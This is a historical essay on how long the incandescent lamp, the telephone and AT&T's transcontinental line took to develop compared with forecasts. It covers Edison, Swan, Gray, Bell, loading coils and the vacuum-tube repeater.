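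Edison announced the result on 16 September 1878 in the New York Sun's *Edison's Newest Marvel*. "I have it now!" he told the reporter. He said that other inventors considered it a triumph to run ten lights from one machine, but that he could run a thousand, or even ten thousand, and "the number may be said to be infinite". He claimed he could light all of lower New York with fifteen or twenty of Wallace's dynamos and a 500-horsepower engine. The wires would run underground like gas pipes, each house would have a meter, and the lamps would fit on the existing gas burners. The newspaper added that light costing $2.50 to $3 with gas would cost 12 to 15 cents with electricity.

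Edison said the public would learn how bright and cheap the lights were "in a few weeks", or as soon as he could protect the process, but he gave no calendar date. If "a few weeks" means about six, he was promising a demonstration by the end of October 1878.

| Event | Date | Time since the interview appeared |
|---|---|---|
| First promising carbon-thread lamp | 22 October 1879 | 13 months |
| Public showing at Menlo Park | 31 December 1879 | 15½ months |
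| Pearl Street station opens in New York | 4 September 1882 | nearly 4 years |

On that reading, the demonstration took about eleven times as long as he had promised. He gave no date for lighting lower New York, but he described it alongside the demonstration, and a reader could easily have thought the few weeks applied to both.

The news caused a panic when it reached London. On Tuesday 8 October *The Times* printed Edison's statement that he had just solved the problem of subdivision, along with an excited account from the New York paper, as *The Spectator* reported that Saturday. British investors owned all the gasworks in the United Kingdom and probably more than half of those in foreign cities. Shares in many gas companies fell by £3 to £17 each, and *The Spectator* expressed surprise that they hadn't halved.

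The magazine itself was inclined to believe that Edison had subdivided the light, but it distrusted the price. It expected large-scale production to be costly and underground insulation to be very expensive, and it thought most of the profit would go to some wealthy company with the power to dig up streets. Its writer knew much less about electricity than the experts did, but shrewdly separated the question of whether the light could work from that of when it would be profitable.

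When Edison had a working lamp, at the end of 1879, gas shares fell only 5 to 10 per cent, less than when he had merely promised one. The Spectator's *Mr. Edison's New Achievement* put this down to experience, since shareholders now wanted to see the light before they threw away their property.

### What Edison thought was missing

Edison seems to have believed what he told the reporter. According to *Conceiving the System*, an account by the Thomas A. Edison Papers at Rutgers University, he thought of an electric light as something like a telegraph instrument. Platinum melts if it gets too hot, so the lamp needed a switch that would cut the current just before that happened. Edison had been designing electromagnetic switches for years. He thought the missing component was a heat regulator, and given his record, he could reasonably expect to finish one in weeks.

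Edison and his assistants built dozens of regulators that autumn. With every one, the light flickered intolerably or was too faint, or the platinum melted or broke. By then he had backers, including J. P. Morgan and the Vanderbilt interests, and in November they persuaded him to hire Francis Upton, a physicist trained at Princeton and in Germany. The staff now did the reading they had skipped, going through old patents and rivals' designs, and Edison studied the gas industry, whose service he meant to copy exactly.

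The study of whole lighting systems produced a requirement unrelated to keeping a lamp alight. Gas customers could turn off one light without affecting the others, and Edison wanted the same for electric lamps. This meant connecting the lamps in parallel, each with its own path between the two main wires. But the mains then had to carry the combined current of all the lamps.

How much current a lamp needs depends on its resistance:

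power = current × voltage = current² × resistance

Take two lamps that each use 100 watts, at the end of a supply wire with a resistance of 0.1 ohm.

| | 1-ohm lamp | 100-ohm lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Current, amperes | 10 | 1 |
| Voltage across the lamp | 10 | 100 |
| Power lost in the wire, watts | 10 | 0.1 |

The loss in the wire also depends on the square of the current, so a tenth of the current means a hundredth of the loss. Edison could instead use thinner wire and save copper. A wire with a hundredth of the cross-section has a hundred times the resistance, or 10 ohms, and with the 100-ohm lamp it still loses only 10 watts. Charles Batchelor, Edison's closest assistant, noted in November 1878 that a competing low-resistance design "would want enormous large conductors". That much copper would have made the system far too expensive.

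It is unclear exactly when Edison understood this. Invention & Technology dates it to the end of 1878. The Thomas A. Edison Papers show that he had linked high resistance with parallel circuits as early as November 1877, but not when he recognized the saving. The need for high resistance made the lamp harder to build. Platinum has low resistance, so the filament had to be a long, thin wire wound into a spiral, and the spirals kept breaking.

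In January 1879 Edison tried to find out why his platinum melted sooner than it should. He concluded that air absorbed into the hot metal's pores weakened it, so he decided to enclose the metal in a vacuum. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *The Platinum-Filament Lamp* follows the search for a pump. The laboratory's hand pump was too weak, and the nearby universities could not supply a Sprengel pump, which used falling mercury to carry the air away. A New York glassblowing firm made Edison a Geissler pump. By mid-August his staff were combining the two designs, because the Geissler worked faster and the Sprengel reached a higher vacuum.

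Once the bulbs held a good vacuum, the lamps no longer needed a regulator, so the finished lamp did not include the device on which Edison had based his announcement. Platinum was still expensive, so he spent much of the summer looking for more of it, though this search also proved unnecessary. He wrote to mining districts and American ambassadors, and had four young men work on extracting platinum from the sand left over at gold mines.

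Edison had tried charred paper in his earliest lamps, but it burned up in the air that the hand pump left. The new pumps made carbon worth trying again. The Thomas A. Edison Papers' *The Carbon-Filament Lamp* quotes the first newspaper account of the successful lamp, in which Edison idly rolled compressed lampblack between his fingers until it became a thread. The laboratory had plenty of lampblack because it was making parts for his telephone transmitter. Batchelor tried for two weeks to make spirals out of it, but failed.

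In the early hours of 22 October 1879, Batchelor tried a straight piece of carbonised cotton thread instead, about thirteen thousandths of an inch thick. Its resistance was 113 ohms at first and later 140. It initially gave half a candle's light. After thirteen and a half hours the men added battery cells until it was as bright as three gas jets, and an hour later the bulb overheated and cracked. Electric companies used to celebrate 21 October in honour of a lamp that burned for forty hours, but Invention & Technology reports that the laboratory's records contain no evidence of such a lamp.

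Even then Edison did not have a product. Upton wrote home on 2 November that Edison's valuations rested "on his hopes more than his realities", and a week later that the team still couldn't make what they wanted. On 16 November Upton reported the first lamp that did what they wanted. Its filament was a small horseshoe of charred cardboard.

The component missing from household electric lighting, loosely described, was always a small lamp that lasted, and anyone in the field could have said so in 1859. But a schedule requires a more specific description, such as "a regulator, which is like the switches I already make", and Edison got the specifics wrong. The two requirements that survived, high resistance and a very good vacuum, did not appear in the interview.

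### Joseph Swan and the pump he had to wait for

Joseph Swan, who later became one of England's leading lamp manufacturers, began experimenting with carbon about thirty years before Edison's thread lamp. Between 1848 and 1860 he carbonised strips and spirals of paper and card and lit them inside a stoppered bottle or a glass bell. They soon failed, partly because the carbon warped and partly because some air always remained. The piston pumps of the time could not remove much more of it.

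Better pumps came from people who were not trying to make lamps. Hermann Sprengel invented his in 1865. Mercury ran down a long glass tube and trapped bubbles of air, slowly removing the air from the vessel at the top. In 1875 William Crookes described his improvements to the method, which he had made for his radiometer, a scientific instrument that needed a nearly perfect vacuum. Howell and Schroeder write that Crookes's paper led Swan to work on lamps again. Two years later, through an advertisement about radiometers, Swan found Charles Stearn, a young bank clerk who knew how to handle the pumps.

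The new vacuum revealed another missing component, a way to remove gas from the carbon. Stearn would empty a bulb as far as the pump allowed, but as soon as he turned on the current, gas came out of the carbon and spoiled the vacuum. He and Swan solved this by heating the bulb and running a strong current through the carbon while still pumping. Straight carbons still buckled, but arched ones gave good results. In a lecture that Chemical News printed in the second half of 1880, Swan reminded his Newcastle audience that he had shown them such a lamp working two years earlier. That demonstration came roughly a year before Batchelor's thread.

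Swan could not have made the lamp in 1860 through skill with carbon alone. A forecaster trying to date it would have had to watch the makers of scientific instruments, and even their progress would have indicated only the earliest possible date, as engine weights did for flight. The Sprengel pump was ten years old when Swan returned to the problem, and some of his delay came from not knowing what people in another field could already do.

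In the lecture, Swan also complained about an article in *Scribner's Magazine* for February 1880, which Edison had endorsed. It called Edison the first to use carbonised paper and the first to use carbon in such a vacuum. Swan politely denied both claims. He seems to have been right, and the Thomas A. Edison Papers describe charred paper as a common material in earlier lamps. But Edison's thread also had the high resistance that a large network needed. Swan developed very thin carbons early in 1880, when he learned to toughen cotton thread with sulphuric acid before carbonising it. By the time of the lecture, his filaments were less than a twentieth as thick as the thinnest of the older carbons and, he said, needed a twentieth of the current. Whether Swan or Edison found the missing component depends on whether it only had to be a carbon that lasted or also had to run cheaply on a long wire.

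### What the doubters argued

Most of the famous doubts date from the first half of 1879, after the few weeks Edison had allowed himself had run out. Martin (1922) collects them as examples of contempt in *Forty Years of Edison Service*, the New York Edison Company's admiring history of itself, but some were more thoughtful than that. In January, the physicist John Tyndall said that, knowing how intricate the practical problem was, he would rather see it in Edison's hands than in his own. Martin takes this to mean that Tyndall thought the problem was hopeless, but it reads more like a compliment to Edison and a warning that the work would be difficult.

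William Preece, one of England's best-known electricians, went much further. In February he told the Royal United Service Institution that subdivision was "an absolute ignis fatuus", a will-o'-the-wisp. He had worked through the theory in an article that year in the *Philosophical Magazine*, which Foussereau reported on for French physicists in *The electric light*. Preece concluded that the energy reaching each lamp would fall with the square of the number of lamps. Ten lamps would each get a hundredth of the energy that a single lamp would, so all ten together would give far less light than one.

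The result is easy to reproduce. Suppose a generator with a fixed voltage E and an internal resistance r feeds n lamps in parallel, each with a resistance R, and ignore the wires. Each lamp then receives

P = E²R / (R + nr)²

If nr is much larger than R, the power per lamp falls as 1/n², as Preece said, but if nr is much smaller than R, adding lamps hardly changes it. The table gives each lamp's power as a percentage of what it would get alone, using resistances I made up for convenience.

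| Lamps connected | 1-ohm lamps, 1-ohm generator | 100-ohm lamps, 0.1-ohm generator |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 98 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 83 |

Preece's conclusion was correct for equipment like that in the middle column. It would have seemed natural because, as Edison recalled, many electricians held that a generator's internal resistance should equal the resistance of the circuit outside. Matching the two draws the most power from a given battery but wastes half the energy inside it. Edison wanted to sell his electricity, so he made the internal resistance small and delivered about 90 per cent of the energy to the outside circuit. With a hundred lamps, the generator in the right-hand column delivers about the same share. Preece had usefully shown that subdivision would fail with low-resistance lamps on an ordinary generator, but he presented this as proof that subdivision would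 always fail.

Martin also quotes a London book of 1879 that accused people like Edison of forgetting the conservation of energy when they talked of "indefinitely subdividing" the current. This was a fair criticism of the New York interview. At the end of 1879 a correspondent for *The Times* visited Menlo Park and, as The Spectator reported, found that each horsepower fed eight lamps. At that rate the 500-horsepower engine could have run about 4,000 lamps. Edison had spoken of running ten thousand from a single dynamo and planned to use at least fifteen dynamos. But no physical law prevents a fixed amount of power from being divided among many small lamps, as Swan pointed out in his lecture. Dividing an arc does involve some loss, he said, but with glowing carbon the power used is exactly proportional to the light, whether a lamp gives 10 candles or 100.

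Meanwhile, the House of Commons set up a select committee on 28 March 1879 to consider whether town councils should be allowed to adopt electric lighting and whether gas companies should be allowed to supply it, as Hansard's *Lighting by Electricity* records. Nearly all the evidence concerned arc lamps. On 16 May the chairman, the scientist and politician Lyon Playfair, asked a witness about the rumours from America. The witness replied that Edison had never put forward any practical statement "that would induce any scientific man to pay much attention to it".

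The witness's answer was accurate, though Martin finds it flippant. In May 1879 Edison had platinum spirals that lasted a few hours at best, and no carbon lamp. The witness was describing what Edison had shown so far, but people have since read it as a forecast.

A witness from the gas industry argued that his company could easily absorb the competition from arc lamps. They threatened only street lighting, which was 10 per cent of the gas output in London, and the company's sales grew by at least 8 per cent a year. Even if it lost every street lamp, it would make up the loss in little more than a year. His reasoning about arc lamps was sound, but Edison was aiming to replace the gas lighting that made up the other 90 per cent of output.

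According to Martin, the House of Commons committee took no notice of Edison in its *Report from the Select Committee on Lighting by Electricity*, which went to print on 13 June 1879. Playfair stayed curious, and on 27 October, five days after the thread lamp, he asked in *Letter from Lyon Playfair to Thomas Alva Edison* whether the light was ready to show and whether he could visit Menlo Park before he sailed for England.

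Shortly before Edison's success, a writer named Stone, whom Ptak (2008) quotes, observed that people had at first expected far too much of electric light and now probably valued it too little. Stone then attacked Edison's apparatus. The broken promise of 1878 had made the true report harder to believe. In January 1880 *The Engineer* responded to news of the carbon lamp with an article headed "Mr Edison's latest electric light". The magazine's modern retrospective, *January 1880*, interprets "latest" as a sign of weariness.

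### From a lamp to a power station

The *New York Herald* broke the story of the carbon lamp on 21 December 1879, and on New Year's Eve hundreds of people came through a winter storm to see Menlo Park lit by working lamps powered by a generator. Lower New York had to wait until 4 September 1882, when the Pearl Street station began serving about a square mile of Manhattan. Ptak calls it the first commercial power station, though the Thomas A. Edison Papers' *A Big Bonanza* also names an early Edison station in London.

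Edison had sketched most of what the system would need in the 1878 interview, including meters and underground wires, so he knew about these gaps, but he hadn't worked out how much there was to do. He had expected to use Wallace's dynamo, but it was an arc-light machine, and in 1879 his staff had to design their own generator. They thought about meters and underground conductors only occasionally while they were still working on the lamp, and gave them more attention once commercial development began.

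In Martin's book, Edison lists the rest of the work. The network had to accept current from many different points, and its voltage had to be the same near the generator and far from it. The other lamps had to keep working normally when one broke. The meters had to be accurate, cheap and easy to read. He also needed lamp holders, switching gear and devices to stop excessive currents.

Edison also had to make the lamps in quantity. When he started a lamp factory at Menlo Park in the autumn of 1880, no other industry could supply the tools or the experience. Howell and Schroeder write that his staff made their own electrical instruments because they could not buy suitable ones. Apart from a blower, the only machinery was a screw pump that lifted mercury for the vacuum pumps. Skilled glass workers did most of the rest by hand.

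The lamp and the network also limited each other. A higher voltage would have saved still more copper, but filaments became unstable at high voltages, so Edison settled on 110 volts as a compromise. Swan doubted the whole plan, telling his Newcastle audience that Edison's way of branching separate wires to every lamp was simple but would not work "except for very short distances". The size of the Pearl Street district suggests that Swan had a point, since a single station could light only part of a city, though Edison had always expected to need several.

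Accounts differ on how long this took. Edison remembered facing the task in early 1878 and having a successful system a year and a half later, which would be the second half of 1879. He can only have meant the lamp and the demonstration. Robert Friedel and Paul Israel's history of the invention covers the four years from his first announcement to the start of commercial service in New York, according to American Heritage's *Edison's Electric Light* (2026), a review of their book. Both are reasonable ways to date electric lighting, and they differ by about three years. After the crowds left Menlo Park, Edison took another thirty-two months to open Pearl Street, more than twice as long as he had spent finding the lamp.

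## Telephony: two inventors at once, and a later deadline that was met

In January 1875 Elisha Gray, a professional electrical inventor in Chicago, realised that a simple device could send speech along a wire. Unlike Edison, who announced a lamp he did not have, Gray went back to improving the telegraph. Alexander Graham Bell, a teacher of the deaf with little mechanical skill, received the telephone patent fourteen months later.

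By 1909 the company that grew out of Bell's patent needed an amplifier for long lines, which nobody yet knew how to make. Its president nevertheless told the organisers of a San Francisco fair that the company would try to have a line across the continent ready for them. The line opened less than four weeks before the fair.

### Why an interrupted current garbles speech

A telegraph key switches a current on and off. In 1861 Johann Reis, a German schoolmaster, applied the same principle to sound in an instrument he called a telephone. When someone sang or spoke near it, a membrane vibrated, and each vibration opened and closed an electrical contact.

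An on-off current keeps the rate of the vibrations, which listeners hear as pitch, but loses their size and shape. The shape distinguishes "ah" from "ee" on the same note. The table shows one vibration for each of two vowels. The numbers are invented, and 10 is the steady current when nobody is speaking.

| Moment | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air pressure, first vowel | 2 | 9 | 4 | −1 | −7 | −7 |
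| Air pressure, second vowel | 8 | 1 | 6 | −5 | −1 | −9 |
| Switched current, either vowel | on | on | on | off | off | off |
| Varying current, first vowel | 12 | 19 | 14 | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| Varying current, second vowel | 18 | 11 | 16 | 5 | 9 | 1 |

The switch turns both vowels into the same buzz, so Reis's instrument could carry a tune, but words came through badly if at all. Hounshell (1981), in *Two Paths to the Telephone*, quotes one of Gray's patent attorneys, who called it "merely a toy" that worked only with careful handling. When it did carry some speech, the contact had probably stayed closed and pressed harder and softer, so the current varied without stopping.

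An inventor could produce a varying current by moving a piece of iron near an electromagnet, which generates a weak current in the coil. Or he could vary the resistance in a battery circuit, since current equals voltage divided by resistance.

### Gray had the parts and Bell wanted the result

Early in 1874 Gray found his nephew giving himself electric shocks in the bathroom. The boy had connected a zinc bathtub to a circuit. A vibrating reed switched the current on and off, and an induction coil smoothed the interrupted current into a wave. When he rubbed the tub, it hummed at the same pitch as the reed. Gray was so impressed that he resigned as superintendent of Western Electric, the telegraph manufacturer he had helped to found, to work on these currents full time.

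By May he was showing telegraph experts a receiver made from an electromagnet and a metal diaphragm, which reproduced tones faithfully. He correctly recognized that he still needed a transmitter for speech, but he thought it would have to be a complicated machine with a separate part for each tone in the voice. On 1 January 1875 he changed the pressure between two contact points in an experimental transmitter and found that he could imitate many vocal sounds. He concluded at once that a much simpler device would do.

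Gray didn't build it, because he and his backer wanted a multiplex telegraph, which would send many messages over one wire at once. Western Union, the dominant telegraph company, would have paid almost any price for that. Yet after Gray's demonstrations, a Western Union official told *The New York Times* that operators would "in time" talk to one another instead of telegraphing. He was right, but he gave no date. A trade journal replied with an old joke about a voice line from Philadelphia to New York that closed because the Philadelphia operator's breath smelled of bad whisky.

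Bell was also trying to build a multiplex telegraph, with much worse equipment. He made his own apparatus, and at first he couldn't keep an interrupter running for more than a few seconds. But his family had taught speech for three generations, and he knew how the voice worked. In the summer of 1874 he concluded that a current would carry speech if it rose and fell exactly as the air pressure did, but he did not try it then. According to LitBit's *The History of the Telephone*, a copy of Herbert Casson's 1910 book, his theory was correct, but he didn't realise that the feeble current from a moving magnet was strong enough.

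An accident on 2 June 1875 changed his mind. Bell and his assistant, Thomas Watson, were testing a multiplex telegraph with tuned steel reeds when one reed stuck. Its contact was screwed down too tightly, so the circuit stayed closed instead of opening and closing. Watson plucked the reed to free it, and Bell heard the twang in another room. The reed's movement over its magnet had generated a continuously varying current strong enough to reproduce the sound.

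On 1 July the two men sent what Bell called "vocal sounds", though not words, between a pair of diaphragms with magnets. Bell's backer, Gardiner Hubbard, was unimpressed and wanted him to work on the telegraph instead. Gray heard what Bell was doing and wrote to his attorney in October that the work was scientifically interesting but had "no commercial value at present".

Later that month Gray saw two boys playing with a pair of cans joined by a string, and he understood how to build an electric version. A diaphragm would move a wire up and down in a liquid that conducted poorly, and the resistance would fall as the wire went deeper. He knew this would work because his old firm had sold liquid devices for adjusting resistance, but he waited more than three months to write the idea down.

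### What is disputed about 14 February 1876

On 14 February 1876 the Patent Office received both Bell's patent application and Gray's caveat, a formal notice of an unfinished invention. Both described a transmitter that varied the resistance of a circuit. The office issued Bell's patent on 7 March. On 9 March Bell sketched a liquid transmitter, and the next day Watson heard him speak through it.

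Gray's attorney reported at the time that the caveat had arrived later in the day than the application. The commissioner therefore refused to open an interference, the procedure for deciding which of two inventors came first. The attorney said Gray could still force one by filing a full application the next morning, but advised against it. Gray's backer told him to concentrate on the telegraph, and Gray dropped the matter.

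Some writers think Bell cheated. The encyclopedia article *Elisha Gray* reports a claim by the author Evenson that Bell's lawyer learned what was in Gray's caveat over the weekend before the filing and added the idea to Bell's application. Seth Shulman similarly charged in a 2008 book that Bell stole the key idea behind the telephone. American Heritage's *Did Alexander Graham Bell Steal Telephone Patent* (2008) rejects this as contrary to the evidence. Invention & Technology's *The Bell-Gray Controversy* finds a major technical error in Shulman's theory and says Bell used the liquid transmitter to confirm a theory he already had.

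There are grounds to suspect that Bell copied the liquid transmitter. His paragraph on variable resistance was an afterthought in an application that mostly described his magnet instruments. It suggested mercury as the liquid, a strange choice because mercury conducts well. Hounshell says it is unclear how Bell arrived at the idea or when the paragraph entered the final text. But Bell had been working on a varying current since at least the previous summer. The first commercial telephones, in 1877, were little more than improved versions of his 1875 magnet instruments, so even if he copied the liquid transmitter, he did not need it for the product.

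If Bell did copy from Gray, the coincidence of 14 February is not evidence of simultaneous invention, but the events of 1875 still are. In January Gray discovered he could imitate vocal sounds by changing the pressure on a contact, and in July Bell sent vocal sounds with magnets. They reached the same conclusion within seven months, by different methods.

### Three more transmitters in thirteen months

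Bell's telephone barely worked. The speaker's voice supplied all the energy in the line, and Inventors Digest's *Who Invented the Telephone* says the instrument lacked the power for practical distances. A transmitter that varied a battery's current could do much better, because the voice would only have to control the energy. Using liquid to vary the current was messy, and the obvious alternative was a loose contact between two solids. Pressing the solids together lowers the resistance, which is roughly what Gray had come across on New Year's Day 1875.

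Emile Berliner, a young German immigrant who worked in a Washington dry-goods shop, filed a caveat for a loose-contact transmitter on 14 April 1877. Edison applied for a patent on 27 April, and by early 1878 he had settled on a button of compressed lampblack carbon. In May 1878 David Hughes, a former music professor living in London, published his own work on loose contacts, named the device a microphone and declined to patent it. Edison accused William Preece, the electrician who later called divided electric light an illusion, of passing the idea to Hughes, and accused Hughes of taking it. American lawyers were still fighting over the carbon transmitter in the 1890s.

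In 1874 a forecaster could have seen that speech transmission was close. A good receiver existed, suitable currents were being demonstrated in public, and the missing transmitter could be made from parts already on sale. Predicting who would solve the problem was much harder. The rule that worked for flight was to pick whoever had the most practice with the missing component. Gray had better training, a better workshop and a head start, so a forecaster following that rule would have wrongly picked him.

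The two men differed mostly in how much they valued the result. Two weeks after filing, and before he had heard a word through his instrument, Bell wrote to his father that he was "sure of fame, fortune and success". Gray watched Bell demonstrate the telephone that June and still thought its commercial value would be limited. An observer might have guessed that a speech teacher would persist where a telegraph man would not, but it would have been hard to be confident. Nobody listing candidates for the carbon transmitter in 1876 would have thought of Berliner.

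### Why a voice fades along a wire

A stronger transmitter added less distance than one might expect. John Mills, an engineer who helped build the coast-to-coast line, explains in AT&T's *Bell Telephone Quarterly* (1940) that on the best line of 1911 speech lost a tenth of its strength in the first sixty miles, then a tenth of the remainder in the next sixty, and so on:

current after x miles = starting current × 0.9^(x/60)

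| Distance from New York | Current left | Power left |
|---|---|---|
| 60 miles | 90% | 81% |
| 900 miles (Chicago) | 21% | 4% |
| 2,100 miles (Denver) | 2.5% | 0.06% |
| 3,360 miles (San Francisco) | 0.27% | 0.0008% |

Mills says that the energy falls by a tenth. But the measurements in Shaw's *The Conquest of Distance by Wire Telephony* (1944), a history by another engineer on the project, fit only if the current falls by a tenth. Power is proportional to the square of the current, so it falls faster.

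Doubling the power in New York would have extended the range by only about 200 miles. Making a voice as loud in San Francisco as it was in Denver would have taken more than eighty times the power. A more sensitive receiver would not have helped either, because it would also have picked up more stray current from neighbouring wires.

Engineers could reduce the loss itself. For a line of two bare wires on poles, the loss per mile is roughly

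(R/2) × √(C/L) + (G/2) × √(L/C)

For each mile of line, R is the resistance of the wire, G is the leakage between the two wires, C is their capacitance (how much charge they store between them), and L is their inductance (how strongly they oppose changes in the current). In dry weather the first term is much larger than the second, so raising L reduces the loss. Quadrupling L halves the first term. The line then carries the same power with less current, so less of that power is lost in the wire, as with Edison's high-resistance lamps.

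The English mathematician Oliver Heaviside had worked out much of the theory. The easiest way to add inductance was to put coils in the line, but people who tried this failed because they didn't know how far apart to place them. Around 1900 George Campbell, who worked for the Bell company in Boston, and Michael Pupin, a professor in New York, independently found that the coils had to be evenly spaced and close together compared with the length of the electrical wave. Pupin won the patent after a long legal contest and sold the rights to Bell. With a "loading coil" about every eight miles, speech could travel roughly twice as far.

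Quadrupling L doubles the loss from leakage, the second term of the formula. This loss is small in dry weather but matters in rain. The company put coils on its heavy copper line from New York to Chicago in 1901 but removed them in 1905 because they made the line worse in bad weather. The better porcelain insulators needed to fix this weren't ready until 1910.

### What AT&T had in hand in 1909

Loading reduced the loss but could not put energy back. That required a repeater, a device partway along the line that received a faint current and sent out a stronger copy. Telegraph repeaters were easy to make because the incoming current only had to work a switch, but a telephone repeater had to copy every variation in the current. In 1904 Herbert Shreeve, a Bell engineer, made a commercially usable one in which a receiver shook a carbon transmitter. At its best, in the middle of the line from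 New York to Chicago, it made the line sound 300 miles shorter. But it amplified some tones more than others and weak voices less than strong ones, and it didn't work on lines with loading coils.

John J. Carty, chief engineer of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company (AT&T), which headed the Bell group, arrived in San Francisco in the autumn of 1908. Historical Snaps' *The First Transcontinental Telephone Call* (2026) notes that the city still showed damage from the 1906 earthquake. Local businessmen were planning an exposition for the opening of the Panama Canal and wanted a telephone line to the East by then. AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, who was also in town, asked Carty about the line. Carty studied the prospects with his staff and reported favourably.

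It is unclear how firm the promise was. Shaw writes only that Vail told the organisers the company would try to provide the service. PBS's *An Overconfident Boast* (1999) says that Vail announced the service outright in 1909 and that calls could then travel 2,000 miles. But the company didn't reach Denver, which is about that far from New York, until the end of 1910. Shaw puts the limit at the time of Carty's trip at well under half the distance across the continent, so the promise was bolder than the PBS figure suggests.

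In a memorandum of 8 April 1909, Carty wrote that he expected loading coils to carry speech from New York as far as Denver, but that beyond that "we must have the repeater". His staff largely understood how to load heavy copper lines, and he talked of success with this within two years and hoped for it within one. His forecast was good. The engineers approved the method in 1910, the first conversation between New York and Denver took place on 29 December of that year, and the line opened to the public on 8 May 1911.

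He gave no such estimate for the repeater. He said that nothing in the nature of the problem was discouraging and asked for more staff. The date therefore came from the fair's calendar, not from any measure of how close the repeater was to being ready.

Carty had better reasons than the fair to want a repeater. He calculated that one that worked evenly on loaded lines would have saved $7 million on the circuits already built. He also warned that wireless experimenters in Europe and America needed the same device and might develop it first.

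In December 1910 Frank Jewett, who ran the transmission work under Carty, calculated that reaching San Francisco without repeaters would take wire weighing 774 pounds a mile, against about 435 for the existing heavy wire, and new coils and insulators from coast to coast. He called this economically unsound. The line was therefore technically possible without repeaters, but AT&T needed them to make it affordable.

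### Three amplifiers

On 1 April 1911 Carty approved a four-part plan. Engineers would improve Shreeve's repeater, look for an entirely new kind, work out the best circuit for connecting repeaters, and find out what was wrong with the loaded lines. Jewett thought a new repeater would need moving parts with practically no inertia, which meant electrons or electrically charged gas. He asked the physicist Robert Millikan to recommend someone who understood them. Millikan sent his student Harold Arnold, who had joined Western Electric, the Bell group's manufacturer, in January 1911.

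The mechanical repeater improved quickly. The engineers lightened its moving parts and raised its natural pitch to the upper end of the voice range, where it did less harm. By September 1912 the repeater was good enough to try on a loaded line. Arnold meanwhile built an amplifier around a stream of charged mercury vapour. The incoming current passed through a magnet that pushed the stream from side to side between two electrodes, which produced a stronger current with the same variations. The amplifier worked well, but it was noisy and hard to start and keep going.

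On 30 and 31 October 1912, Lee de Forest, an independent wireless inventor, showed AT&T his audion, a glass bulb with most of the air removed. A hot filament inside gave off electrons, a positively charged plate attracted them, and a wire grid between the two controlled the flow. Because the grid sat close to the filament, a small voltage on it affected the flow as much as a much larger voltage on the plate. Wireless operators had used the audion for years to detect faint signals, but with currents as strong as those on a telephone line, it filled with blue haze and stopped working.

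Arnold saw it the next day and immediately attributed the haze to too much gas in the bulb. Fast electrons struck gas molecules and knocked more electrons loose, and the grid lost control of the current. He needed a much better vacuum, as Swan had for his lamp, and again somebody outside the field had just described a suitable pump. Arnold also replaced the filament and, with his colleagues, removed a part of de Forest's circuit that trapped charge on the grid. AT&T bought the rights, and on 18 October 1913 a vacuum-tube repeater went into commercial service in Philadelphia, on a line between New York and Baltimore.

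Irving Langmuir of General Electric had also improved the vacuum, and the two companies fought over the patent all the way to the Supreme Court. According to AT&T's *Quarterly*, the court decided that a higher vacuum was not an invention, but that if it had been one, Arnold would have been its inventor.

### A line that howled

Even a perfect amplifier would not have been enough in 1909, because a repeater in a loaded line howled when engineers turned up the gain. A telephone line carries speech both ways over the same wires, so some of a repeater's output can return to its input. If the repeater multiplies the current by a gain g and a fraction f of the output comes back, the howling starts when g × f reaches 1. If a twentieth comes back, the gain must stay below 20 to avoid howling.

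In the usual circuit, f depended on how much the lines on the two sides of the repeater differed electrically. Mills and a colleague, R. S. Hoyt, measured the loaded lines that ended in Chicago and found no two sufficiently alike. Young men also spent a summer riding along the line between Philadelphia and Pittsburgh, measuring one coil after another, and their readings rarely agreed from one day to the next. Lightning was magnetising the coils' iron cores without leaving visible damage, so the company had to design new coils with air gaps in their cores.

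Campbell recommended a different circuit with two amplifiers, one for each direction. Each line then had to match only an artificial line beside it in the repeater station, not the real line on the other side. W. L. Richards had invented this circuit in 1895, but it had gone unused because there was no good repeater. Hoyt made it affordable by finding a simple network that could replace the bulky artificial line.

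Stable coils and a balanced circuit were hidden components. The company had known since before 1909 that repeaters failed on loaded lines, but Mills writes that people blamed the repeater for faults that lay partly in the lines. The engineers found the real causes in time because the 1911 plan had people working on the lines and circuits at the same time as the amplifiers. If they had waited for a good amplifier before looking at the lines, they would not have discovered the lightning problem until a year or two before the fair.

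### Was it skill or luck?

Crews began closing the gap west of Denver in the summer of 1913, before any vacuum-tube repeater was in commercial use. They built about 475 miles of new pole line across Utah and Nevada. Near the Great Salt Lake they washed each insulator in spring water, because salt dust on damp insulators let current leak. They put up the last pole on 17 June 1914.

Carty had ordered that nobody talk across the whole line before Vail, so the engineers tested it only in sections. Vail spoke from coast to coast on 29 July 1914. The official opening came on 25 January 1915, with Bell in New York and Watson in San Francisco. *The New York Times*, in a report that Aphelis reproduces, called Bell's the first human voice heard across the continent, but Vail's had been heard six months earlier. Morven's *The First Transcontinental Call* says that AT&T delayed the launch to fit the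 exposition celebrations. That may be partly true, but Shaw describes a good deal of work in those months on noise, interference between circuits and staff training.

The target was unusually easy to plan for. Unlike Edison in 1878, AT&T's engineers could specify what they needed, because they knew the distance and could calculate the loss and the amplification required. The finished circuit lost 60 decibels and its repeaters restored 40, so about a hundredth of the original power arrived (every 10 decibels is a tenfold change in power). The company also had money and nearly six years. Shaw says the organisers had first planned the fair for 1914, and if he is right, a postponement gave the engineers an unexpected extra year. Vail's call came within the original year, but the public opening came after it.

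AT&T seems to have been lucky to get the audion. Its research group did not invent the device and had overlooked it for years, and Shaw admits to considerable chagrin about this. An interviewee quoted in *Tom Farley's Landline Telephone History* says even de Forest was "just plain lucky" to have come across the three-part tube. Arnold needed skill to see within a day what was wrong with the audion, but he could only do that because somebody brought him one.

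Yet the deadline probably did not depend on the audion. For a few days in January 1915, AT&T ran the coast-to-coast line with improved mechanical repeaters instead of tubes, and Shaw calls the service fairly satisfactory. That spring it also ran the line with Arnold's mercury repeaters, which did well in some respects. Without de Forest, AT&T could probably have opened on the same day with a worse line. Shaw and Mills were company men writing celebratory histories, so "fairly satisfactory" may be generous, but they had no obvious reason to flatter a device the company had abandoned. On this evidence, AT&T met the date mostly through skill, though the quality of the line owed more to luck.

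The standard for success was also low. In bad weather the loss on the line roughly doubled, and attendants had to adjust the repeaters by hand. By 1920 engineers had improved the repeaters enough that they removed the loading coils from the transcontinental line. Speech then travelled about three and a half times as fast, which made echoes less troublesome, and the line carried twice the range of tones.

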